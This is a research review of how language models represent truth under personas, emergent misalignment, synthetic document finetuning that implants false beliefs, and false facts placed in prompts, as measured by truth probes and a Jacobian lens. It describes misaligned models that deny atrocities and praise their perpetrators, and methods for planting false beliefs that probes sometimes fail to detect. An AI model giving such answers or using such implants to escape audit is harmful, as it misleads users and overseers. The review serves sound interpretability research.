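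Sturgeon and colleagues induced the personas in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B in four ways. The first was to describe the character in a system prompt, and the second was to put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life into the context without naming the character. The third was to finetune the model on 300 answers written in character. The fourth and most thorough, Open Character Training, trained the model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the character and then to describe itself as that person. They trained the probes on Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements and applied them at the last token of a statement placed in the user's turn.

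A chat format and a persona prompt shift all of a probe's scores, so a raw score means little here. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore put the scores for each model on a common scale:

z = (s − s_F) / (s_T − s_F)

where s is the raw score of a statement and s_F and s_T are the averages for ordinary false and true statements. A typical false statement gets 0 and a typical true one gets 1. Suppose s_F is −4 and s_T is 4. A claim that moves from −1 to −0.6 goes from 0.375 to 0.425 on this scale, which is a lift of 0.05.

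Persona finetuning also lifted the endorsed falsehoods by the same amount on average in Llama, and by 0.04 in Qwen. After finetuning, these claims averaged 0.43 in Llama, compared with 0.86 for true claims that the persona would accept. The finetuned model had adopted the role, answering identity questions as the character 98.4% of the time. When it speaks as Darwin, it asserts that the aether carries light, but on average it encodes such claims as false. When challenged, it stood by them only 14% of the time.

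The average of 0.43 is still well above the level of an ordinary falsehood. Finetuning raised it only slightly, so most of that gap was there before. The probe may be responding to plausibility, since a superseded scientific theory is a more plausible falsehood than a city placed in the wrong country.

### Endorsed and rejected falsehoods

The role affected the probe's scores selectively. Sturgeon and colleagues measured this with a "protection gap", the change in score for falsehoods the persona would endorse minus the change for those it would reject. At layer 56 of Llama, the gap in the probe's raw units was 0.86 for system prompts, 0.93 for finetuning, 0.46 for 32 biographical facts and 0.56 for Open Character Training. The gap was positive for all 15 personas under the first three methods and for 14 under Open Character Training.

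The gap of 0.93 can't be compared with the lift of 0.05, because the gap is in raw units and the lift is on the calibrated scale. The gap also arises mostly because the scores of rejected falsehoods fall. With a system prompt, for example, no scores rose at layer 30. They fell by 0.91 for endorsed falsehoods and by 1.88 for rejected ones, a gap of 0.97, and by 2.38 for simple truths that hold in any era.

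Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on plain text still ranks true statements above false ones in a chat format. In Llama, it did at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it performed at chance between layers 24 and 30. The breakdown by kind of statement comes from layer 30, so it deserves less weight than the results at layer 56.

The control results are also less clear-cut than the paper's main text implies. In Llama, matching biographical facts produced a gap of 0.88 at layer 30. Facts from the lives of the other personas produced a gap of 0.67, about three-quarters as large, and encyclopedia facts with no biography produced one about a third as large as the matching facts did. Much of the effect in Llama therefore doesn't depend on which person the model is playing. In Qwen, only the matching facts produced a positive gap.

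### Training that moved the readout

Sturgeon and colleagues compared the personas with emergent misalignment, in which finetuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, also makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Their three misaligned models gave harmful answers to 6% to 12.6% of a set of open-ended questions, while the original models gave none.

| Training | Change in Llama 3.3 70B | Change in Qwen 3 8B | Falsehoods measured |
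|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | +0.04 | Those the persona would endorse |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 (layer 30), +0.20 (layer 56) | +0.09 | Those the persona would endorse, minus the change in those it would reject |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 | Denial of historical atrocities and praise for their perpetrators |

The claims that moved most in the misaligned models were about history, although the training data were about medicine. In Llama, ordinary false facts moved 0.01 toward the true end of the scale, while claims that deny atrocities moved 0.29. A shift of 0.29 still leaves a typical falsehood closer to the false end. The misaligned models also maintained false claims when challenged far more often than the persona-finetuned models did. The misaligned Llama model did so in 56% of challenges.

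The rows of the table don't measure quite the same thing. Only the middle row subtracts the change in a control group, and the falsehoods differ in kind. Calling a dictator a "visionary leader" is partly a value judgement, while the existence of the aether is a question of fact. But the denials are also plain factual claims, and they moved about as much as the praise, so the difference in kind probably isn't the whole explanation.

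The amount of training also differs. To control for this, Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, as many as in the medical dataset, with the same settings. The lift was 0.17, compared with 0.44 for emergent misalignment. More training on a role may therefore move the readout further than 300 examples did, at least in the larger model. In Qwen, the same amount of character training lowered the score slightly.

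Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary persona training selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment alters its view of the world. As support, they report that the truth direction hardly turned under persona finetuning (the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.97, where 1 means no change) but turned much further in the misaligned Llama (0.58). However, the first figure is from layer 30 and the second from layer 56. At layer 56, the average cosine was 0.82 for persona finetuning and 0.40 for Open Character Training, a larger turn than in the misaligned model. How far the direction turns is therefore a poor measure of how deeply a model has absorbed a set of claims.

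The rise from emergent misalignment does not depend on retraining the probe. With the original model's probe and scale, the rise for atrocity denial in Llama was 0.48, larger than with a retrained probe. The results for Open Character Training are less clear. Its gap of 0.20 shrank to 0.04 with the original probe, and grew to 0.39 when Sturgeon and colleagues kept the original direction but reset the scale. In case the probe was detecting historical subject matter, they also removed the direction that separates endorsed from rejected falsehoods, and 61% of the gap remained. Some movement along the truth direction seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

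### Why one study found a reversal and the other did not

Gemma's readout reversed after a conversation of a few turns, while the readout of a Llama model finetuned to be Darwin barely changed. This difference is too large to come from how the results are presented. On Sturgeon and colleagues' scale, the scores of a typical true claim and a typical false claim would have to move by more than 1 in total to reverse their order.

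| Difference | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues | Has either tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3, 4 to 27 billion parameters | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B | Size only, within Gemma |
| Probe's training data | Answers to questions, with and without opposite day | Statements on their own | Opposite-day data made little difference |
| Token | "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply | End of a statement in the user's turn | Moving the statement to the model's turn made little difference |
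| Source of the role | Turns in which the model argues for the claims | A description, a biography or finetuning on general questions | No |
| Claims | Consciousness and chakras | Superseded beliefs from history | No |

Model size probably doesn't explain this result. The effect grew with size in Gemma, so a 70-billion-parameter model should have shown a large one. A difference between model families could still explain it.

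The most obvious candidate explanation is the source of the role, because only one of the two designs puts the disputed claims into the context. In the chakras script, the model repeatedly asserts claims about chakras. Darwin's system prompt gives his period, his manner and the limits of his knowledge, and every persona is finetuned on the same 300 questions, with topics such as whether people can truly change. The model therefore has to infer that Darwin would have accepted the aether. In a fair comparison, Llama would defend the aether as Darwin for several turns before the reading.

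The token may matter in a way the check in the table doesn't cover. Sturgeon and colleagues moved the bare statement into the model's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues always asked a question first. Poulis and colleagues found that a question about correctness rotates the truth direction, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking a question might itself affect which role the model takes.

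### A character's belief and the actual state of affairs

A model that plays a role might still represent the real facts separately. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for separate representations of the facts and of a character's beliefs, using stories in which the character can be mistaken. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one version of the story. The claim "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is true in both versions, but Noor believes it only in the one where she sees the swap.

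Zhu and colleagues trained two probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B, one to predict whether the claim is true and one to predict whether the character believes it. The two labels agree in only half of the cases, so a probe can't predict the belief just by detecting the truth. Many heads outside the earliest layers encoded whether the claim is true. Probes on most heads predicted the character's belief only at chance, but those on a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy, and some heads encoded both truth and belief. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar probes on a model that processes video, where many heads encoded the character's perspective.

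The model appears to use this information. When Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations towards "the character believes it, but it is false", Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on questions about characters with false beliefs, but fell from 95% to 85% on questions about characters with correct beliefs. Pushing the activations in a random direction changed neither accuracy by more than two points.

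Zhu and colleagues describe the representation of the actual state as the model's own belief. But both the pitcher's contents and Noor's belief about them come from the story, so the experiment separates two things that the context states or implies. It does not show that a model still represents a fact learned in training when a character believes otherwise.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) propose an explanation for the separation in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. When a text says that Anna believes a cup is blue although it is really red, a model stores each colour in a general-purpose "slot" that doesn't mark it as belief or reality. A separate mechanism, located at the question, selects which colour to read out. Changing the slot's contents affected answers about reality as strongly as answers about belief.

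If role-play works the same way, a probe's result could depend on whether it is applied before or after that selection. This would fit the results of Lampinen and colleagues, who probed after a question, and Sturgeon and colleagues, who probed without one. The explanation is speculative because Anna's cup and Noor's pitcher have no colour or contents outside the text.

### Fictional and invented statements

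Some statements are neither true nor false of the real world. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of these statements in 21 models. The first kind comes from well-known fiction, such as a statement that SpongeBob's home town of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. The second kind uses invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The statements cover cities, medicines and word meanings.

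In their probe experiment, they trained a probe with only real truths labelled true, then trained it again with either the fictional or the invented statements also labelled true. The share of real truths that the first probe accepted and the second rejected stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. An earlier version of the paper, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), covered 16 models and found that invented statements moved the probe's boundary most. In the later version, the order of invented and fictional statements is less consistent.

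In a second experiment, they put 100 of these statements before a question about a real truth. The models stopped accepting many truths they had accepted before. For cities, the median share of truths lost this way was 51% to 53% after invented statements and 27% after fictional ones.

The two experiments don't show that the models' internal states are stable and only their answers are fragile. In the probe experiment, the model read the same text each time, and only the labels given to the probe changed. The context changed only in the second experiment, where Dies and colleagues measured answers instead of activations. A model could also stop calling a statement true by choosing "neither true nor false", which may be a natural choice after a hundred statements about places that don't exist.

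*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), examines which claims a model is likely to stop believing. They probed sentences of the form "Given x, P" and defined the stability of a claim P as the share of other claims x, among those the model doesn't reject, that leave P above the threshold for belief. If P stays above the threshold for 88 out of 100 such claims, its stability is 0.88. Typical stability was 0.88 for claims about cities, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines.

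When a user repeatedly challenged claims that the probe had rated equally probable on their own, the less stable claims shifted more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. This may explain why claims about chakras and consciousness shifted but those about the aether did not. The first set may have less support from the rest of what a model represents as true. Measuring the stability of both sets in one model, before any role-play begins, would test this.

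## Training on documents marked as false

A label marking a claim as false has to work differently in a training document than in a prompt, because it can affect later answers only through the model's weights. When someone later asks about the claim, the label is no longer in the context, and the model may have learned the claim without the warning, as in the earlier example of documents about Rome.

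Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) put such labels on training documents as part of *Believe It or Not*, a larger study of synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The study also shows what the same training does without labels, and how far a truth probe can confirm that a model has come to represent a false claim as true.

### How SDF works

SDF starts from a "universe context", a multi-paragraph description of a world in which the false claim is true. The supporting detail makes the claim more believable and answers questions the claim would otherwise raise. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the length of a year on Earth might be different, and the description can explain why it isn't.

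A language model then lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes ideas for each kind, writes the documents, then criticises and revises them. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per false claim, averaging about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict the text, as in its original training.

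Every synthetic document began with a short tag that the model read but was not trained to predict. Models trained without the tag and the web pages kept mentioning the implanted claim in answers to barely related questions. Adding both made such mentions much rarer, and the models still accepted the claim when it was relevant to the question.

The documents instilled a claim best when they agreed with the universe context and restated the claim directly. Their realism mattered much less. Earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues had suggested that models learn more from sources that look reliable, so Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none. The choice of citations did not affect how well the documents instilled the claims, but replacing technical language with everyday language made them less effective on some measures.

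### Four grades of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, one per model, and sorted them by how hard they expected each to be to implant.

| Grade | Claims | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
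| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | News reports in the training data |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Assad's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |

The grades are rough, but a measurement supports them. Before any finetuning, Slocum and colleagues recorded the probability the model gave to the false answer in two-option questions about each claim. This probability predicted fairly well how firmly finetuning would implant the claim, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures. The model's own rating of each claim's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

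### Belief depth

A model might learn an implanted claim only as a phrase to repeat when asked about it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from the original training. They divide it into generality, robustness and internal representation.

Generality concerns whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model trained on it to write code for a smart oven, to describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the real fact. SDF models generally used their implanted claims, except the egregious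 ones, in both practical tasks and more distant reasoning. The variety of the documents was important. Models trained instead on paraphrases of the universe context did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones.

Robustness is whether the model's belief in a claim survives a challenge. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This general falsity label, given after training instead of during it, lowered belief only slightly. The models also mostly held their position through four turns of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions. They gave up claims much more often when a system prompt had merely asserted them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that a hybrid method, prompt-conditioned SDF, also holds up less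 well under push-back than ordinary SDF.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues let Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and prompted it to look for contradictions. It changed its position in at most 10% of cases. One answer about cakes described 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F as the temperature.

The egregious claims were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. This behavior can't be classified neatly as belief or disbelief, which is one reason to look at the model's activations.

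### What ordinary truth probes found

For the third part of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on 200 questions unrelated to the implanted claims. Each question described something, such as a Colombian airline, and offered one right and one wrong category for it. The probe's input was the activation at the last token of the answer, in layer 35 of the finetuned model. The probe also worked on Marks and Tegmark's statements.

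They then applied the probe to two-option questions about the implanted claims. A question counted as a success for the implant only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the real answer as false. A model that represented both the square law and the cube law as true would therefore fail.

SDF passed this test for most claims, but not the most egregious ones. The training raised the probe's score for the falsehood and lowered its score for the fact it replaced, as one would expect if the model now represented the falsehood as true instead. But the probe, like Lampinen and colleagues' first probes, was trained on questions where the true answer was also the answer the model should give. If it classifies 450°F as true, that could mean only that the model represents 450°F as the right answer to give.

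The format of the question also affected the results. When the answers were full sentences in a conversation, the probe often classified the false version as true even in the original model, which had never seen the documents. Results in that format are therefore hard to attribute to SDF.

*What happens when you train models on false facts* applies a mass-mean probe to three egregious claims in two smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The table shows the probability the probe gave each claim.

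| Implanted claim | 3B, before | 3B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False instructions for baking cakes | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The probe's output rose in every case, but a rise alone doesn't show that training made the model represent a claim as true. In the larger model, the baking claim's score rose by 0.38 but ended just below 0.5, so the probe would still classify it as false. The dwarf planet claim already scored at least 0.85 before training, so SDF accounts for little of its high score afterwards.

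In the same experiments, the gap between plainly true and plainly false statements shrank in the larger model, from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The post attributes this to training on falsehoods. However, training the model on mathematical reasoning also shrank the gap, to 0.75, so a change of subject could account for much of the decrease.

### A stricter test with adversarial probes

An ordinary probe is fitted without any implanted claims, so it could miss a feature that marks them as false. Slocum and colleagues designed a second test to look for such a feature. They used SDF to implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 20 more topics that they did not implant. They then trained linear probes at layer 15 to separate true from false statements in 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the one left out.

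The probe is trained on the real truth values of the other implanted claims, so it has a good chance of finding anything they share. If every implanted claim were false, a probe could succeed by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents. The 20 implanted true claims prevent this, because the probe has to classify them as true even though they also come from such documents.

These adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five before it. When Slocum and colleagues removed the true implanted claims, which let the probes use the shortcut, the probes detected more of the events before the cutoff, but two still passed as true to a substantial degree.

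The failures on later events are unsurprising, because those events happened after the model's original training cutoff and it had no stored knowledge with which to reject a false report. A person who knew only the documents could not tell which reports were false either. The three earlier events are better evidence that SDF can override stored knowledge, because the original training data probably described what really happened, but this evidence comes from only a few news stories and one 8-billion-parameter model.

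Slocum and colleagues call the undetected claims "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge, meaning that no direction in activation space separates them. Their test shows only that a direction learned from 59 other topics fails on the remaining one, at one layer. A different direction might work for that topic alone, but it would be hard to interpret because a probe fitted to a single claim could use almost anything about it.

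### Why a detectable claim need not be a disbelieved one

A probe can separate two groups of claims by a difference unrelated to whether the model represents them as true, just as a person can tell facts learned last week from facts learned at school while believing both. The adversarial probes could therefore have detected falsehoods that the model now represents as true.

SDF leaves differences of this kind. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after finetuning on a narrow subject, including 20 models made with SDF. The change in activations carried information about the training documents, even on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Adding that change to the finetuned model's activations made it write text resembling those documents. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect.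 Slocum and colleagues left out ordinary web pages to save computation when they implanted their 40 claims, so these traces may have been unusually strong in the model they probed.

The probe had to separate true implanted claims from false ones, so a trace that both share wouldn't help it, but a difference in tone might. To see what the probe relied on, Slocum and colleagues compared its direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Some of the related features concerned truth, as one would hope, such as one for false claims about geography and history. Others responded to words about being normal or typical, and pushed the probe towards "true". Synthetic documents use words that express surprise far more often than web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues think the probe may have exploited this. The documents often present the false claim as unexpected but correct, so the model could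 represent it as both surprising and true.

One group of features that pushed the probe towards "false" also responded to "what if" scenarios, such as how much helium would lift an elephant. These features are harder to dismiss because they may mean that the model represents an implanted claim partly as a hypothetical, which is closer to disbelief than surprise is.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model believes a claim when it is only playing a role, which could happen even if the claim passes every test. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that existing measures can't distinguish the two cases, and suggests implanting harmful beliefs because a model might refuse to role-play those. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether SDF has worked requires essentially the same techniques as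 checking whether an ordinary model holds a belief, so using SDF does not avoid the problem of measuring belief.

### Labels on the training documents

Slocum and colleagues added the labels to find out whether SDF would still work when the model was told that the documents were false. They put one of two notices at the top of every document. The short notice described the document as "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data" to make models believe something false. The long notice also summarized the universe context and identified which parts of it were false.

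The notices had less effect than Slocum and colleagues expected. Both weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the subtle claims and the events before the cutoff. A more conspicuous notice, which called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective on those claims. The researchers did not test the notices on events after the cutoff.

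They also tried labels in conversations. SDF works about as well with invented exchanges between a user and an assistant, as long as the model learns to predict both sides. Labeling a claim as false in the user's question or the assistant's reply again weakened the model's belief in only the egregious claims.

| Training text | Egregious claims | Subtle claims and events before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
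| Documents with a short notice | Weaker belief | Little or no change |
| Documents with a notice that names the false parts | Weaker belief | Little or no change |
| Conversations with a notice in the question or reply | Weaker belief | No change |
| Documents with an instruction to pretend | No belief | Partly weaker belief |
| Conversations with a system prompt to pretend | No belief | No belief |

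These results come from three behavioural tests. The model answered open questions about the claim, chose between a true and a false option, and read full descriptions of both versions and judged which was more likely. Slocum and colleagues plotted the scores but did not state them as percentages, and they applied their truth probes only to models trained on unlabelled documents.

The labelled experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to assert a claim from documents that call it false. It doesn't directly show that the model encodes the flagged claim as true. This is reasonable to infer for the subtle claims and earlier events, because the labelled and unlabelled models behaved alike on them, and ordinary probes usually classified such claims as true in models trained without the label. But behaviour and readouts can conflict, as they did in the personas that Sturgeon and colleagues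 finetuned, so testing the inference would require running the probes on the labelled models.

### When the model learned to pretend

The last two rows of the table show results from training that added an instruction to the label. In the conversations, a system prompt contained the whole universe context, labeled it a false set of facts, and instructed the model to pretend to the user that it was true. The assistant's replies then followed the false account. After training, Slocum and colleagues questioned the models without the system prompt, and the models no longer accepted the claims at any grade tested.

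The same idea worked less well in documents, where a preamble summarised the false account and told the model to pretend it was true. This completely stopped the model from adopting the egregious claims. It also substantially lowered scores when the model compared the two full descriptions, but on the other measures the model still adopted the more plausible claims.

Slocum and colleagues think that the instruction makes the model adopt a role, and that training then changes the part of the model responsible for role-play without changing its ordinary truthful character. Sturgeon and colleagues explain persona training similarly.

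The experiment doesn't exclude a less interesting explanation. The system prompt contained the entire false account, so the model could predict the assistant's replies by reading it, and training put little pressure on it to store the claims in its weights. The documents provide some evidence against this, since their preambles also described the false account and the plausible claims still took hold. But a preamble that summarises the account may leave more for the model to memorise. Training on the same conversations with the same account in the system prompt, but without the instruction to pretend, would separate the two explanations, because if the claims still failed to take hold, the role would not be what blocked them.

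### Why the labels made so little difference

When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether the labelled documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and identified the documents as false. The original Llama model also rated unlabelled documents on most of the topics tested as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as labelled ones, but it still learned the claims during training.

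Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may not use this ability during training, when its only task is to predict the next word and nobody asks it to judge the source. Or it may identify the document as false and still learn its content.

The training objective makes the second explanation plausible. Suppose a labelled document says that professional bakers set their ovens to 450°F. Training raises the probability of "450" at that point, whether or not the label is there. The model could learn a narrow rule that "450" follows only in labelled documents, but it could also make "450" more probable everywhere. Little in the training data penalises the broader change, because the web pages in the mixture seldom discuss oven temperatures for cakes. The tag in ordinary SDF gives this explanation some support, since it limited how often the model brought up the claim but didn't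 stop the model from accepting it.

It is harder to explain why the notices worked on egregious claims. Perhaps the model relies more on a notice that agrees with its strong prior knowledge. But egregious claims are also the hardest to implant, so the notices may slightly weaken belief in all claims, with a visible effect only on these. Belief typically emerges between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and by 10,000 the more plausible claims score high on direct questions. With 40,000 documents, a notice could cancel much of the evidence without lowering those scores. However, scores on the comparison of full descriptions had more room to fall, and the notices had little effect there either, which counts against this explanation. Repeating the experiment with 2,000 to 5,000 documents would be a better test.

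Applying a truth probe to the training documents could help separate the two explanations that Slocum and colleagues propose. Researchers would probe the activation at the end of a false claim, once with a falsity notice before the claim and once with a neutral notice of the same length. If the two readings matched, the model would probably not be using the falsity notice when it processed the claim. If the probe classified the claim as false after the falsity notice, but the trained model later encoded the same claim as true without the notice, the model would have used the notice and still absorbed the claim.

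Researchers would have to take the readings early in training, before the model accepts the claim in every context. The readings would show only what the model represented while it read, not whether this influenced what it learned. To test that influence, researchers could add a vector during training that pushes the model's representation of each false claim towards the "false" end of the truth direction. If the model still came to accept the claim, representing it as false while reading would evidently not be enough to prevent the model from learning it as true.

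## False facts placed in the prompt: two readouts that disagree

Two studies used different readouts to test how models represent a falsehood asserted in the prompt, and got opposite results. Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes usually classified such falsehoods as true. Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that words such as "false" and "wrong" ranked at the top of a Jacobian lens readout when the prompt asserted a falsehood.

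### Convincing system prompts

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting. For each of their 24 false claims, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible. The researchers kept the prompt that worked best on a test in which the model compared full descriptions of the true and false versions, so the results show what a carefully selected prompt can do. Pasting the description of the false world directly into the system prompt worked less well on every measure.

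The selected prompts also changed answers to indirect questions. One claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include psychology courses, without mentioning Fibonacci, the prompted model recommended the courses and cited the invented research. Its answer closely resembled that of a model finetuned on documents about the claim.

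The truth probe's results matched this behaviour. On the two-option questions, the probe usually classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false, as it did for SDF claims, except when the claim was egregious. A system prompt could therefore reverse the probe's classifications without changing the model's weights, much as a few turns of conversation did in Gemma.

But the prompted claims did not hold up well when challenged. In one debate, a system prompt had led the model to say that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022, when they had rejected it. By the third challenge, the model called its account "problematic", though it still did not give the real result. The warning about having been finetuned on something false also made prompted models give up their claims much more often, though it had little effect on SDF models.

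Slocum and colleagues then ran the truth probe with this warning in place. The warning lowered the probe's scores for prompted claims more than for SDF claims, so the score for a prompted claim depended on whether the context also gave a reason to doubt it. This doesn't settle what the probe tracks, because the warning also changes which answer the model is supposed to give.

A prompt that openly told the model to pretend a claim was true produced a similar pattern. The model did well on direct questions but much worse when it also had to scrutinise its reasoning. This suggests that a convincing prompt may work partly like an instruction to pretend, so the model answers within the prompt's assumptions without accepting them.

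The stricter adversarial probes also distinguished most prompted falsehoods from true statements. Slocum and colleagues conclude that a prompted model "knows" the statements are false, but this evidence doesn't establish that. The false claims contradict what the model learned in training and the true ones don't, so a probe might detect the conflict without detecting which of the two the model represents as true. The ordinary probes were also applied to a 70-billion-parameter model and the adversarial ones to an 8-billion-parameter model, so perhaps neither model would produce both results.

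### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text. Unlike a truth probe, it doesn't need statements labelled true or false.

The estimate starts from a small change to a middle-layer activation, which alters the model's final-layer activations at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of numbers that relates the two changes. It differs from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over many texts and token positions:

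J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_middle)

The lens multiplies a middle-layer activation by J and then applies the step that normally turns the final activation into word scores:

scores = W · norm(J h_middle)

Here W contains one vector for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and norm is a rescaling step. Suppose activations have two coordinates and, on average, a change in the first triples by the time it reaches the final layer, while a change in the second stays the same. Multiplying by J then turns an activation of (1, 2) into (3, 2). If the vector for "false" is (1, 0) and the vector for "the" is (0, 1), their scores before rescaling are 3 and 2, so "false" ranks first. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by J and would rank "the" first.

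Sutradhar and Roger fitted a lens to Qwen3-8B using 24 general reasoning texts. At each token and layer, they took the ten highest-ranked words and counted how many were on a list of falsity words, 15 in English and 35 in Chinese. Their main figure averages this count over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36. A value of 0.5 means about one falsity word for every two top-ten lists.

The list is broader than its name suggests, since it includes "confusion" and "misunderstanding" in English and words for "contradiction" and "myth" in Chinese. A high count could therefore mean that the model represents a conflict between the prompt and its stored knowledge, but not which of the two is right.

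### The falsity signal in an ordinary model

Sutradhar and Roger placed each fact inside a tag in the system prompt. They took one set of readings at the closing tag, the first point where the model has read the whole fact. The table also includes two kinds of finetuned model.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Average falsity count |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
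| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | A false fact from another SDF model | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False, not seen in training | 0.013 |

The original model's count was far higher for false facts than for true ones, even though the prompt presented both in the same way. Ordinary SDF almost eliminated the signal for the fact it implanted but left much of the signal for other false facts, so finetuning on false documents does not simply stop the lens from working.

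Sutradhar and Roger also averaged the count over the tokens of a response, with a similar result. The original model seldom accepted the false fact in its own answers, so for this comparison it had to read responses written by the prompt-conditioned model. Its falsity signal could therefore partly be a reaction to text it would not have written. Measuring at the end of the tag avoids this problem because no response has begun.

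The lens may still have detected an objection that the model was about to state. In a related experiment, the original model acted on the tagged false fact in only 30% of its responses, so it probably disputed the fact in many of the others. *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* describes a similar case, in which a verdict that seemed suppressed was a word the model was about to write. If the same happened here, the falsity signal would match the model's behaviour rather than reveal a hidden doubt.

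### Training a model to accept facts in a tag

SDF needs a separate training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would accept any fact placed in the tag, so that they could test how models behave under many different beliefs without retraining for each set. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, trains the model on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts. Each training example puts a fact in the tag, followed by a document that treats it as true. For example, the tag might state that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has vanished, and the document might be a short farewell to the storm. The model learns to predict only the document.

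They added documents about true facts so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. They also used examples to train the model to answer normally when there was no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact.

They then tested the model on facts it had never seen. The "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source, in either the answer or the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1.

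The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier. The rate on false claims from two public datasets (for example, that the actor Akshay Kumar is a haiku poet) rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

The belief rate also combines two changes, acting on the fact more often and mentioning its source less often. In the related experiment, the original model acted on the fact in 30% of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in 8%. Training on 40 facts, with 500 documents for each, raised these figures to 57% and 32%. A model that stops writing "the provided facts state" may now treat the fact as its own knowledge, or may only have learned to leave out the phrase.

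After training, the falsity count for an unseen false fact fell to about the level for a true one. Finetuning can change how a model represents falsity, so a lens fitted to the original model might miss it. Sutradhar and Roger therefore fitted a new lens to each trained model, and the counts for true and false facts in the tag still differed by at most 0.004.

They also placed Marks and Tegmark's false statements in the system prompt, with and without the tag. The original model's counts were 1.46 with the tag and 1.74 without it. The trained models' counts were at most 0.01 with the tag and 0.31 to 0.34 without it. Training therefore weakened the signal for false statements in the system prompt even without the tag, and the tag removed nearly all of what remained.

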